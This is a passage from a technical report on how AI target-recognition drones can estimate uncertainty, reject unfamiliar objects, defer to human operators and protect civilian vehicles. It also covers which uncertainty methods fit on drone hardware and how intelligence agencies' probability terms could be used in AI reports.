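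Unfamiliar objects that closely resemble known ones are the hardest to reject. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested this with photographs of birds. A classifier wrongly accepted 16.3% of the birds from unknown species, but 44.2% of those to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. Better image features improved accuracy on known species but did not solve the problem. In one comparison, a change that raised accuracy on known classes from 10.1% to 49.5% also raised high-confidence false acceptance from 48.4% to 86.9%. Although the test used birds, a crane truck that looks like a launcher poses the same kind of problem. A requirement should therefore set a rejection rate for specific lookalikes as well as an average over all unknown objects.

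### Deferring to a person who also makes mistakes

Chow's rule with a deferral cost of 5 assumes that the operator always gets the answer right. If the operator is wrong with probability h, a deferral costs 5 + 100h, and the drone should answer when

100 × (1 − p) < 5 + 100h, so p > 0.95 − h

If the operator is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.85. The operator's error rate also varies between vehicles. If the operator misjudges 40% of vehicles under tarpaulins, the threshold for those is only 0.55, because passing them to the operator achieves little.

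Learning to defer trains a system to make this comparison for each input, using records of how people labelled the training images. Madras and colleagues proposed a version in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), found that the earlier training method produced a system that never deferred in their setup. The network's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the network always appeared the better choice. This results from the same overfitting that makes networks overconfident.

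Mozannar and Sontag tested their own method on CIFAR-100 with a network that was 79.28% accurate and a simulated expert. The expert was right 94% of the time on some of the 100 categories and guessed on the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, the method was on average 1.60 percentage points more accurate than deferring to the expert when the network's confidence was low. Otherwise the two performed about equally. The gain is modest, and real operators' strengths are less neatly divided by category than the simulated expert's.

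In a newer version, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*) train a system to choose both an expert and the information that expert receives, taking into account the resources each requires. The drone might, for example, send a thermal image along with the ordinary one if the improvement in the operator's judgement justified using the link.

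All these methods depend on an estimate of the operator's error rate. Developers may measure it with rested specialists who have plenty of time, whereas an operator in the field may be tired, rushed or influenced by the confidence the system displays.

### How much deferral one operator can handle

Because the operator can review only three of the four drones' 12 detections a minute, the share that the drones defer determines whether the operator can keep up:

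| Share deferred | Cases per minute | Operator's time in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 40% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 80% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 3.6 | More than is available |

At 30%, the queue keeps growing by 0.6 cases a minute. After an hour, 36 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait 12 minutes for the operator.

Delays begin well before the limit. If deferrals arrive at random and each review takes exactly 20 seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of

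20 × u / [2 × (1 − u)] seconds

where u is the share of the operator's time in use. At 20% deferral, this is 40 seconds, so a case takes a minute on average, including the review. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in that time. At 24% deferral, the average wait before review is four minutes.

At the threshold that kept 800 labels out of 1,000, the operator would therefore spend 80% of their time on deferred cases. More than half of the operator's total time would go to vehicles that the drone had labelled correctly, since these made up 136 of the 200 deferrals. The drones would also defer a larger share of cases in unfamiliar country. If they deferred 60%, they would send 7.2 cases a minute, and the operator would never see most of them.

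One response is to limit the share of cases the system may reject. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the rejection rate below a set value. In unfamiliar conditions, however, a strict limit would force the drone to label vehicles it should leave unlabelled. It would be safer to limit only deferrals to the operator, not abstentions, so that cases beyond the operator's capacity stay "unknown" and nobody treats them as identified. The commander would then have less information but would not receive labels that the drone had reason to withhold.

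### What abstention can do to civilian vehicles

A threshold can improve average accuracy while lowering it for a particular group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text on which networks were known to rely on misleading cues. Average accuracy rose on all five as the networks abstained more. On photographs of faces sorted by hair colour, accuracy fell for the group with the worst results. On pairs of sentences, when the network answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

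One dataset contained waterbirds and landbirds, and the misleading cue was the background of water or land. This resembles the way Shaya's networks relied on the ground. Accuracy for the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as coverage decreased.

The cause is that a misleading cue produces confident errors. If most of the training images taken near military depots show launchers, the network may confidently label a delivery van near a depot "launcher". A threshold removes the hesitant labels and keeps this one. In the drone's trial, the results could look like this:

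| Vehicles | Without threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 60 wrong of 900 (6.7%) | 6 wrong of 760 (0.8%) |
| Civilian | 20 wrong of 100 (20%) | 10 wrong of 40 (25%) |
| All | 80 wrong of 1,000 (8%) | 16 wrong of 800 (2%) |

The error rate among labelled civilian vehicles rises from 20% to 25%, but the number of mislabelled civilian vehicles falls from 20 to 10. A threshold cannot create new errors by itself, so civilians are safer with it if nothing else changes. But a commander who would not act on labels with an 8% error rate might act on those with a 2% error rate, and 10 of the original 20 mislabelled civilian vehicles would still be among them. A requirement should therefore limit the share of all civilian vehicles that receive a military label, as well as the overall selective error.

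Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy in a training method designed to give similar accuracy across groups. When networks were trained this way, abstention improved accuracy for every group. But the developers had to know which group each training image belonged to. For the drone, they would have to record the terrain and surroundings as well as the vehicle type, and they might not think to record the cue that causes errors.

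Conformal prediction, which gives each object a set of possible labels, could also help protect civilian vehicles. *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* (2023) calibrates the method by group for images of plants. Developers could similarly use only civilian vehicles to set the drone's threshold for including the label "civilian vehicle", so that it appears in the sets of at least 95% of them. The drone would not treat a vehicle as a target if its set included that label. This rule would also protect some launchers and trucks that look civilian. The 95% rate would apply only to civilian vehicles drawn from the same population as those used to set the threshold, so it would not cover crane trucks if that population contained none.

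## Which uncertainty methods can run on military hardware?

A rule for returning "unknown" can only be as reliable as the score it uses. Several methods give better scores than plain softmax, but most need extra passes through the network, more memory or special training. A small drone has little computing power to spare.

### Softmax with temperature scaling

A single pass with temperature scaling takes the least computation of these methods, adding almost nothing to the example drone's 12 milliseconds per image. But it applies the same temperature to every image, so a crane truck that gets the same scores as a real launcher will still get the same confidence after the correction.

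### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five or ten, that share a design but start training from different random weights. They tend to agree on images like those in the training set and to disagree more on unfamiliar ones. The system reports the average of their probabilities and can also measure how much they disagree:

disagreement = H(average probabilities) − average of H(each network's probabilities)

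H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one label has probability 1 and largest when all labels are equally likely. Suppose two networks both give a vehicle under a tarpaulin 0.5 for launcher and 0.5 for military truck. Both terms are 0.69, so the disagreement is zero, which suggests an ambiguous image. If one network instead gives 0.95 for launcher and the other gives 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but each network's own entropy is only 0.20. The disagreement is then 0.49, which suggests missing training data.

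Ensembles were the best calibrated method when Ovadia's team tested on distorted photographs. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles clearly outperformed, on unfamiliar inputs, Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation. However, networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, as the variants in Huang and Mayer's aircraft study did with the ARJ21.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, storage and computing of one network. Researchers have tried to reduce these requirements. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) explores building ensembles from pruned networks, which have some of their weights removed. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library for comparing methods, includes packed ensembles, which fit several smaller networks inside one.

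### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the system is in use. The system processes the same image several times with different units switched off, averages the results, and uses their spread to estimate uncertainty. This method requires storing only one network, and developers can often add it without retraining. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty, and its estimates depend on the share of units developers choose to drop.

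The passes do not have to repeat the whole network. If the example drone applied dropout only in the last layers, and these took 1.2 of the 12 milliseconds, it could run the earlier layers once and the last layers ten times in 10.8 + 12 = 22.8 milliseconds. That would fit between two frames, but the uncertainty estimate would leave out any uncertainty that arises in the earlier layers.

### A test on radio signals

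The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) describes how researchers at Virginia Tech compared these methods for the Pentagon's operational test office. They trained networks to distinguish four types of modulation (ways of encoding data in a radio wave), using 12,000 simulated signals ten times as strong as the noise (10 decibels). The test signals had a slightly shifted frequency and were made progressively weaker, down to a tenth of the strength of the noise (−10 decibels).

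A single network gave the correct label a probability near 1 for most strong signals, and this probability dropped abruptly towards 0 as the signals weakened. An ensemble of ten networks gave lower probabilities on strong signals, but they declined more smoothly. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to the ensemble, as did a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value and averages its predictions over samples from that distribution.

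A smooth decline is useful because a system can start to return "unknown" before most of its labels are wrong. But the researchers plotted the probability of the correct label and did not report calibration error, so the ensemble may have been underconfident when it gave lower probabilities on strong signals. They simulated only one kind of interference, random receiver noise, which is simpler than deliberate jamming.

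### Last-layer Laplace approximation

A trained network has one value for each weight, although other values might fit the training data nearly as well. The Laplace approximation represents this range as a bell curve around each trained value. The more a small change in the weight would increase the training loss, the narrower the curve. Applying the approximation only to the last layer keeps the calculation small.

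For a yes-or-no question such as "launcher or not", let z be the list of features that reaches the last layer, s the score, and Σ the matrix that describes the uncertainty in the last layer's weights. The variance of the score is v = zᵀΣz, and the system replaces s with approximately

s / √(1 + πv/8)

This works like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each image. A score of 3 normally gives a probability of 0.95. With a variance of 1 it gives 0.93, and with a variance of 20 it gives 0.73.

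The method limits the runaway confidence that Hein's team proved can occur in ReLU networks. If the features grow by a factor of 100, so does the score, but its variance grows by a factor of 10,000, so the adjusted score levels off. The crane truck is harder to handle, because if its features resemble a launcher's, its variance will be similar to the launcher's.

Developers can add the method to a finished network if they have the training data. For a last layer with 512 features and four labels, the full matrix has about 4.2 million entries and takes up 17 megabytes, which fits in memory on most drone computers but not on a microcontroller.

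### Distance-aware networks

Training rewards a network for separating its known classes. If the training data includes launchers but no crane trucks, the network may discard the details that distinguish the two. The two vehicles may then have nearly identical features, and no calculation on those features can tell them apart.

Distance-aware networks are meant to prevent this. Developers limit how much each layer can stretch its input and add each layer's input to its output, so that noticeably different images should keep different features. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) then replaces the last layer with a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) instead fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and treats an image as unfamiliar if its features are unlikely under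 all of these distributions.

Both methods need one pass through the network and a small extra calculation. But developers must train the network this way from the start, so an armed force that buys a finished one can't easily add either. The networks also preserve distances between inputs only roughly, and may still represent two vehicles as close together when their images differ in a few pixels.

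### Evidential networks

An evidential network also needs only one pass. For each label k it produces a number e(k), called evidence, which is zero or more. The system adds 1 to each to get α(k), adds these up to get S, and calculates

probability of label k = α(k) / S

vacuity = K / S

where K is the number of labels. Vacuity is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. With no evidence for any of the example drone's four labels, each gets a probability of 0.25 and vacuity is 1. With evidence of 20 each for launcher and military truck, both get 0.48 but vacuity is only 0.09. The low vacuity suggests that the image is ambiguous, not unfamiliar.

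This distinction disappears when confidence is high. Every α is at least 1, so the three other labels contribute at least 3 to S. A confidence of 0.93 therefore requires S to be at least 3 / 0.07, or about 43, which limits vacuity to at most about 0.09. If the network labels a crane truck "launcher" with 0.93 confidence, vacuity will be too low to flag the error.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) made a more basic criticism in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. They showed that the training losses proposed for such networks give no incentive to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. A common loss illustrates the problem. For one image it is

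ψ(S) − ψ(α(correct label))

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Take a two-label network and a kind of image that shows a launcher 70% of the time. If the network gives the right probabilities, its average loss is 0.664 when S is 10 and 0.616 when S is 100, and it keeps falling towards 0.611 as S grows. Training therefore rewards ever more evidence, whether there were ten such images or ten thousand. Developers usually add a penalty on evidence for wrong labels, which stops the growth where labels conflict, but the stopping point depends on how heavily they weight the penalty. Vacuity then reflects a design choice and the ambiguity of the labels more than the amount of training data.

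Vacuity could still be useful without being theoretically sound if it identifies errors in practice. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested whether it does on three systems that detect drones.

One system combined video, sound and radio signals to decide whether a drone was present, with artificial noise added to the video and sound. Evidential training raised accuracy from 92.4% to 97.2%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the 1,320 test segments came from only 33 clips (the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 11 points). The entropy of the system's ordinary probabilities ranked a randomly chosen error as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct answer 94% of the time, compared with 88% for vacuity. In a system that tracked drones with ordinary and infrared cameras, vacuity also did slightly worse than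 the plain detection score among confident detections (82% against 87%).

On a thermal camera, the system drew a box with no drone present in 80 of 1,735 frames without evidential training and in 290 with it. These results support the criticism. Evidential training may be worth trying for accuracy, but its separate uncertainty number added nothing useful.

Golovchits and colleagues also tested Dempster-Shafer fusion, a rule for combining evidence from several sensors. It multiplies the sensors' uncertainties, so two sensors that don't conflict and each have an uncertainty of 0.5 give a combined value of 0.25. That makes sense if the sensors fail independently, but not if smoke blinds two cameras at once. When the researchers added noise to all three sensors in the first system, Dempster-Shafer fusion labelled more than 99% of segments "drone", and accuracy fell to 64%, about what it would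 have scored by always giving that answer. A simple average of the probabilities scored 66%.

Even an uncertainty score that ranks errors well needs a threshold. Darling and colleagues, whose drone detector relies mainly on ensembles, list two open questions: how uncertain a system should be before it alerts someone, refuses to decide or starts a fallback, and whether that threshold should differ between military and civilian airspace.

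### The example drone's time budget

The example drone has time for two passes in the 33 milliseconds between frames. A five-member ensemble takes 60 milliseconds, so it cannot run on every frame.

One solution is to run a single network on every frame and the other four only when its confidence is low. The average time per frame is then 12 + 48q milliseconds, where q is the share of uncertain frames. This fits within the time available per frame as long as q is below 44%. Over unfamiliar terrain, q could exceed that for minutes at a time, and the drone would process frames too slowly just when the check was most useful. This method also misses confident errors, since a crane truck labelled "launcher" with 0.93 confidence would never trigger the other networks.

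Running the ensemble before every decision, whatever the first network's confidence, is better. The four drones together produce 12 detections a minute, or about one per drone every 20 seconds. When a vehicle appears, the drone can save the frame and run one extra network on it in the spare time of that frame and of each of the next three. The ensemble's answer is ready about 124 milliseconds after the frame arrived, in which time a truck at 40 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres. This adds only 48 milliseconds of computing every 20 seconds and doesn't interrupt the tracking of new frames. The ensemble still doesn't check vehicles that the first network fails to detect.

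Running the networks side by side would not avoid the limit, because they share one processor. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a drone that uses a network to estimate its position relative to a ship, which takes 180 milliseconds per image. Running several copies of the network on successive images gave more frequent estimates, but the estimates were older on average when they arrived, and the copies used nearly all of the computer's memory and processing capacity.

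### Measured speed and power

Much of the published evidence comes from Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and drones. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) measured a detector for aerial images at 41 milliseconds per image and 11.4 watts on a Jetson Orin Nano. On the larger AGX Orin, the detector took about 15 milliseconds per image (65 images a second). The example drone's 12 milliseconds is therefore realistic for a capable board, but the Orin Nano would be too slow to run this detector even once on every frame.

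Software makes a large difference to speed. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a fruit detector on a Jetson Orin Nano Super took about 29 milliseconds per image with 32-bit numbers. Converting it to 16-bit numbers and compiling it with TensorRT, Nvidia's optimisation software, cut this to 6.2 milliseconds. Five passes would then take 31 milliseconds and just fit between two frames, if preparing the image and processing the results took almost no time. Using 8-bit numbers made it barely any faster.

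Estimating uncertainty with extra outputs from the same forward pass adds very little processing time. *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (2025) added outputs for aleatoric uncertainty to a network that locates objects such as power poles. Processing time on an AGX Orin rose from 106.7 to 107.4 milliseconds. These outputs estimate noise in the data, so they are not designed to recognise an unfamiliar vehicle.

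Programmable chips, whose circuits engineers can configure for one network, could make repeated passes practical. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation*, designed circuits for Monte Carlo dropout on radar images of Chicago and Houston. Three passes took 0.70 milliseconds at 3.8 watts for a small network and 3.64 milliseconds at 4.7 watts for a larger one. A desktop graphics card took 9.65 and 16.73 milliseconds at 112 watts, but a comparison with a Jetson would be more informative because a small drone would not carry a desktop card. The chip's timings come from the design software's reports, not from a running system.

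The same experiment shows that developers shouldn't choose a dropout design by accuracy alone. On the Houston images, the most accurate arrangement was right 87.1% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. Another arrangement was almost as accurate, at 86.5%, and its ECE was only 0.013.

The smallest devices can't hold an ensemble. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for microcontrollers that compares each output with those from the last few time steps. Uncertainty rises if the label, probabilities or features keep changing. The monitor needs no extra passes through the model, and it was typically 30 to 45% faster than ensembles and early-exit networks, which take additional predictions from intermediate layers. It suits a drone that sees each vehicle in many successive frames, but it would miss a consistent error, such as a crane truck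 labelled "launcher" in 30 frames in a row.

The monitor also adjusts its threshold to keep the long-run share of abstentions within a set limit. This has the same drawback in unfamiliar terrain as any other strict limit on rejections.

### What compression does to calibration

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, which introduces small errors into its scores. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves that the top label can't change if every error is smaller than half the gap between the two highest scores. If the example drone scores tank at 5 and launcher at 2, errors smaller than 1.5 can't change the label. If the scores are 2.1 and 2.0, errors of 0.06 in opposite directions could reverse them. Most images have one score well above the rest, so overall accuracy may hardly change even though labels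 change most often in the doubtful cases that abstention is meant to catch.

Experiments on language models fit this account. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Proskurina and colleagues in which reducing models to 4 bits increased calibration error and mostly affected cases where the original model was already uncertain. But *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that 8-bit versions of models that match images with text were often better calibrated if the original training data were carefully selected, and worse if the data came from unfiltered web pages.

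There is less evidence for the detectors that drones carry. The fruit detector stayed almost as accurate at 16 bits, but accuracy doesn't measure calibration. Pruning raises the same concern, because developers usually check that a pruned network has kept its accuracy, and its confidence can change even when its accuracy doesn't.

Developers should therefore fit the temperature and measure calibration on the compressed network while it runs on the drone's computer. Fitting the temperature can correct a general shift in confidence, but it can't restore the order of two labels that quantisation has reversed.

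### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Unfamiliar inputs | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature scaling | One pass | Confidence can stay high | Easiest, with one repeatable score |
| Deep ensemble of five | Five passes, five networks to train and store | Usually the best, but members can share an error | Repeatable, but replacing any member means testing again |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Several full or partial passes, one network | Usually worse than an ensemble | Results vary between runs unless developers fix which units to drop |
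| Last-layer Laplace | One pass and a matrix calculation, no retraining | Limits confidence far from the training data, weak on lookalikes | Repeatable |
| SNGP and DDU | One pass, special training | Designed for them, but may still miss close lookalikes | Repeatable, but setting a distance threshold takes tests with unfamiliar objects |
| Evidential network | One pass, special training | Vacuity cannot be high when confidence is high | Repeatable, but vacuity does not correspond to an error rate |

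Monte Carlo dropout gives random results, which matters most when the confidence is near a threshold. If the confidence from single passes varies with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of ten passes has a standard error of about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.8, a drone whose confidence is near 0.8 might label a vehicle on one run and return "unknown" for the same image on the next. None of the methods reduces the number of independent test cases needed to check that a stated confidence is right.

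Temperature scaling with a check across successive frames is probably the most that will fit on a microcontroller. The Laplace approximation is a sensible addition to a network that a force has bought and can't retrain, provided the supplier shares the training data or calculates the matrix it requires. Developers who can train a new network but have time to run it only once per input should consider SNGP or DDU. Monte Carlo dropout is most attractive on a programmable chip or where there is memory for only one network.

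The example drone has time for an ensemble because it makes few decisions. It could run one temperature-scaled network on every frame and all five networks before reporting a label, and use a distance score, such as DDU's, as a second check. Lookalikes would remain the main weakness, because five networks that have never seen a crane truck may all label it "launcher".

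## Can intelligence agencies' probability terms serve for AI reports?

A good uncertainty score is useful only if its recipients understand it. Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before neural networks and settled on estimative language, a set of standard words tied to probability ranges. Analysts may use the example drone's labels as evidence, so it would be convenient to use the same words for the drone's outputs and the analysts' judgements.

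### From "serious possibility" to fixed scales

Sherman Kent worked on national intelligence estimates at the CIA. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) begins with an officer describing a photographic reconnaissance mission. The officer gives the location of a new airfield as a fact but calls it "almost certainly" military. Kent explains that the evidence, such as the type of aircraft parked there, makes this about 90% likely. The drone's network makes the same kind of inference when it labels a vehicle.

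Kent's interest in such words began with a misunderstanding in 1951, when an estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department had assumed much lower odds. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, assigned probabilities to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. They had started with 11 phrases but decided that intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues objected that the numbers gave language a bogus precision. A later introduction to the essay says that Kent's efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail".

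Fixed scales later became standard. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of seven terms. The UK government says that Defence Intelligence developed a common scale in the early 2000s and that British analysts now use an updated version. The government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current probability ranges.

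| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40 to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
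| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95 to under 100% |

The UK scale has gaps between its ranges. These hardly matter to an analyst, who can choose the phrase that fits best, but a network produces a number first, and that number can fall in a gap. The drone's 0.93 for "tank" is "very likely" on the US scale but falls between two terms on the UK one. An even split between launcher and military truck also falls between two UK terms. The US scale has no gaps, but it stops at 99%, so it has no term for 0.997. A programme that adopts one of these scales would have to add its own rules for such cases.

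The report should also specify which probability scale it uses. Kent found that photo-interpreters, whose work most resembles the drone's, defined the terms their own way, and that their "probable" was about as strong as his "almost certain".

### Likelihood and the basis for it

Directive 203 asks analysts to explain how likely an event is and how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgement. Engineers use "confidence" for the probability attached to a label, which is closer to what analysts call likelihood. The British term for the quality of the basis, "analytical confidence", avoids this ambiguity.

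*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses a fair coin to show the difference between probability and confidence. Most people would give heads a probability of 50%, with high confidence. They might also say 50% for a coin that a stranger could have bent, but with low confidence.

British analysts rate their analytical confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

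Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" has to work out which phrase describes the attack and which describes the evidence. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University traces the rule to complaints from senior readers, which led Robert Cardillo, a deputy director, to call for separate statements in 2013. The paper says the confusion continued after the rule took effect. Agencies define confidence levels differently, and the evidence that makes an event seem likely also affects confidence in the judgement.

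### Two reports from the drone

For the drone, the probability of a label corresponds to likelihood, provided the network is calibrated. The familiarity of the image, the state of the sensors and the match with the operating envelope correspond to analytical confidence. Suppose the network gives two vehicles the same probability:

> Vehicle 14 is very likely (93%) an air-defence launcher. Analytical confidence is high because the image closely resembles launchers in the training data, the camera is working normally, and the terrain and range are within the tested limits.

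> Vehicle 15 is very likely (93%) an air-defence launcher. Analytical confidence is low because the image is unlike the images of launchers in the training data, there is mud on the lens, and nobody has tested the drone over cities.

The softmax output alone would be "launcher 0.93" in both cases. With the extra sentence, the operator knows to get another picture of vehicle 15 before relying on the label.

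The second report still has a problem. The National Intelligence University paper gives a made-up example in which analysts call an invasion almost certain but have low confidence in that judgement, and it describes the combination as nonsensical. Analysts with weak evidence should not be almost certain in the first place. A network can easily produce this combination, because softmax confidence can be high even for an unfamiliar image. For vehicle 15, then, 0.93 is not a likelihood in the analysts' sense, and the drone should leave it out:

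> Vehicle 15 is unidentified. The closest match is an air-defence launcher, but the image is unlike the launcher images in the training data and the lens is muddy.

Under this rule, low analytical confidence leads to abstention, and only high or moderate ratings appear with a probability.

Even a well-founded 93% from the network is based on less information than an analyst's likelihood. Directive 203 calls on analysts to use all relevant information, which would include how many launchers the enemy has in the area. The network uses only the image and the mix of vehicles in its training data, which is why its 0.9 was far too high in the earlier example with 20 trucks for every launcher.

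Confidence ratings may suit machines better than people in one respect, because developers can define "high" exactly, for example as a distance score below a set limit, a passed check on every sensor and a position inside the operating envelope. Testers can then compare labels that have the same probability but different ratings. If the labels rated high are not right more often than those rated moderate, the rating adds no useful information about accuracy.

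### How readers interpret the words

"Unidentified" is a safer description of vehicle 15 than "possible launcher". The second label might fit Kent's usage, since he reserved "possible", with no modifier, for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, but readers disagree about this word more than about any other common probability term. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies, in which some people took "possible" to mean a probability near zero and others one near 50%.

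Other vague phrases have misled readers. Friedman and colleagues recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. The Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds.

Mosteller and Youtz found broad agreement between groups of people on most terms. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, Wark found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions. Both results can hold, since groups may have similar averages while their members differ widely. Petridis and colleagues also cite studies in which people interpreted negative terms such as "unlikely" less precisely, and less in line with official definitions, than positive ones.

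Readers can misread probability terms even when a published scale defines them. Psychologists including David Budescu, Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel have studied the terms used in intelligence and in the reports of the UN's climate panel. In experiments with sentences from the climate reports, Budescu and colleagues found that people read the extreme terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult its conversion table. Their estimates were closer to the official ranges when the sentence gave the numbers beside the term. This is a good reason for the drone to display "very likely (93%)" instead of the phrase alone.

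### What rounding to seven bands loses

The British government says that analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and numbers would make them look too precise. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra precision of numbers is useful. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts about world events from 1,832 volunteers, replaced each with the midpoint of its probability band, and compared the Brier scores before and after.

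Using the bands in Directive 203 made the average score 0.7% worse for all forecasters and 6.1% worse for "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year. Using three equal bands, such as low, moderate and high, made the scores 11.8% and 236% worse, respectively.

Rounding to seven equal bands made the superforecasters' Brier scores 40.4% worse, a far larger loss than with the directive's seven unequal bands, probably because the equal bands are wider at the ends. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of 99%. On the simpler version of the Brier score, the expected score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The directive's top band rounds 99% to 97%, which adds 0.02², or 0.0004, and makes the score about 4% worse. The top band of seven equal ones rounds it to about 93%, which adds 0.0036 and makes the score about 36% worse.

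A calibrated recogniser with many probabilities near 0 or 1 would resemble the superforecasters, so rounding would harm its accuracy more than an average forecaster's. Rounding could help an overconfident network. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts to the midpoints of seven equal bands, the median score for all forecasters improved slightly.

The study is limited as evidence about the drone because it covers predictions of future events, not identification of objects already in view. The researchers also did the rounding themselves, so the losses do not include any from misreading the words. Readers do not reliably assume the midpoint of a band, so the total loss in practice is probably larger.

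A small average loss can also hide a large effect on particular decisions. Under Chow's rule, if a wrong label carries a loss of 100 and a deferral a loss of 2, the drone should answer only when the probability is above 0.98. It should therefore refer a vehicle at 0.96 to the operator but label one at 0.99 itself, even though both are "almost certain". That phrase covers error rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, a difference that matters if an attack depends on the label. A programme could divide the top band further or, more simply, base every decision on the number and use the words only for display.

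### Where the comparison with analysts fails

Analysts write relatively few reports, and a reader who doubts one can ask for the reasoning. A phrase that seems safe for a single judgement allows for regular errors across the 720 detections the four drones produce each hour. If every detection were "almost certain" and the network were calibrated, between 7 and 36 would be wrong each hour.

Directive 203 also requires analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty. The network does not output reasons, and those in the sample reports come from separate monitors that fill in a template. These reasons describe the conditions of the observation but cannot explain why the network output "launcher". An operator who asked for more detail would learn only the distance score or the sensor reading.

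Agreement between reports can also mislead. Kent mentions a standard code for rating reports, in which the best grade means that other independent or reliable sources have confirmed the content. If all four drones carry the same network, they may all label the same crane truck "launcher". An analyst who received these four reports could mistake one repeated error for independent confirmation, so each report should identify the network that produced it.

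There is little official guidance on these differences. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied how to communicate uncertainty in AI-assisted intelligence. According to a summary by the trade association techUK (2024), they recommended that Britain's head of intelligence assessment set standard terms for describing the limitations of AI. They also found that decision-makers trusted such intelligence more when non-AI sources supported it. The government's 2025 explanation of its probability scale does not mention AI.

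### Language models and probability words

Language models can write fluently about uncertainty, so a developer might use one to turn the drone's numbers into a report. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on a similar task. Each model received 100 simulated probabilities, like the results of repeated dropout passes, and chose one term for likelihood and one for uncertainty from fixed lists.

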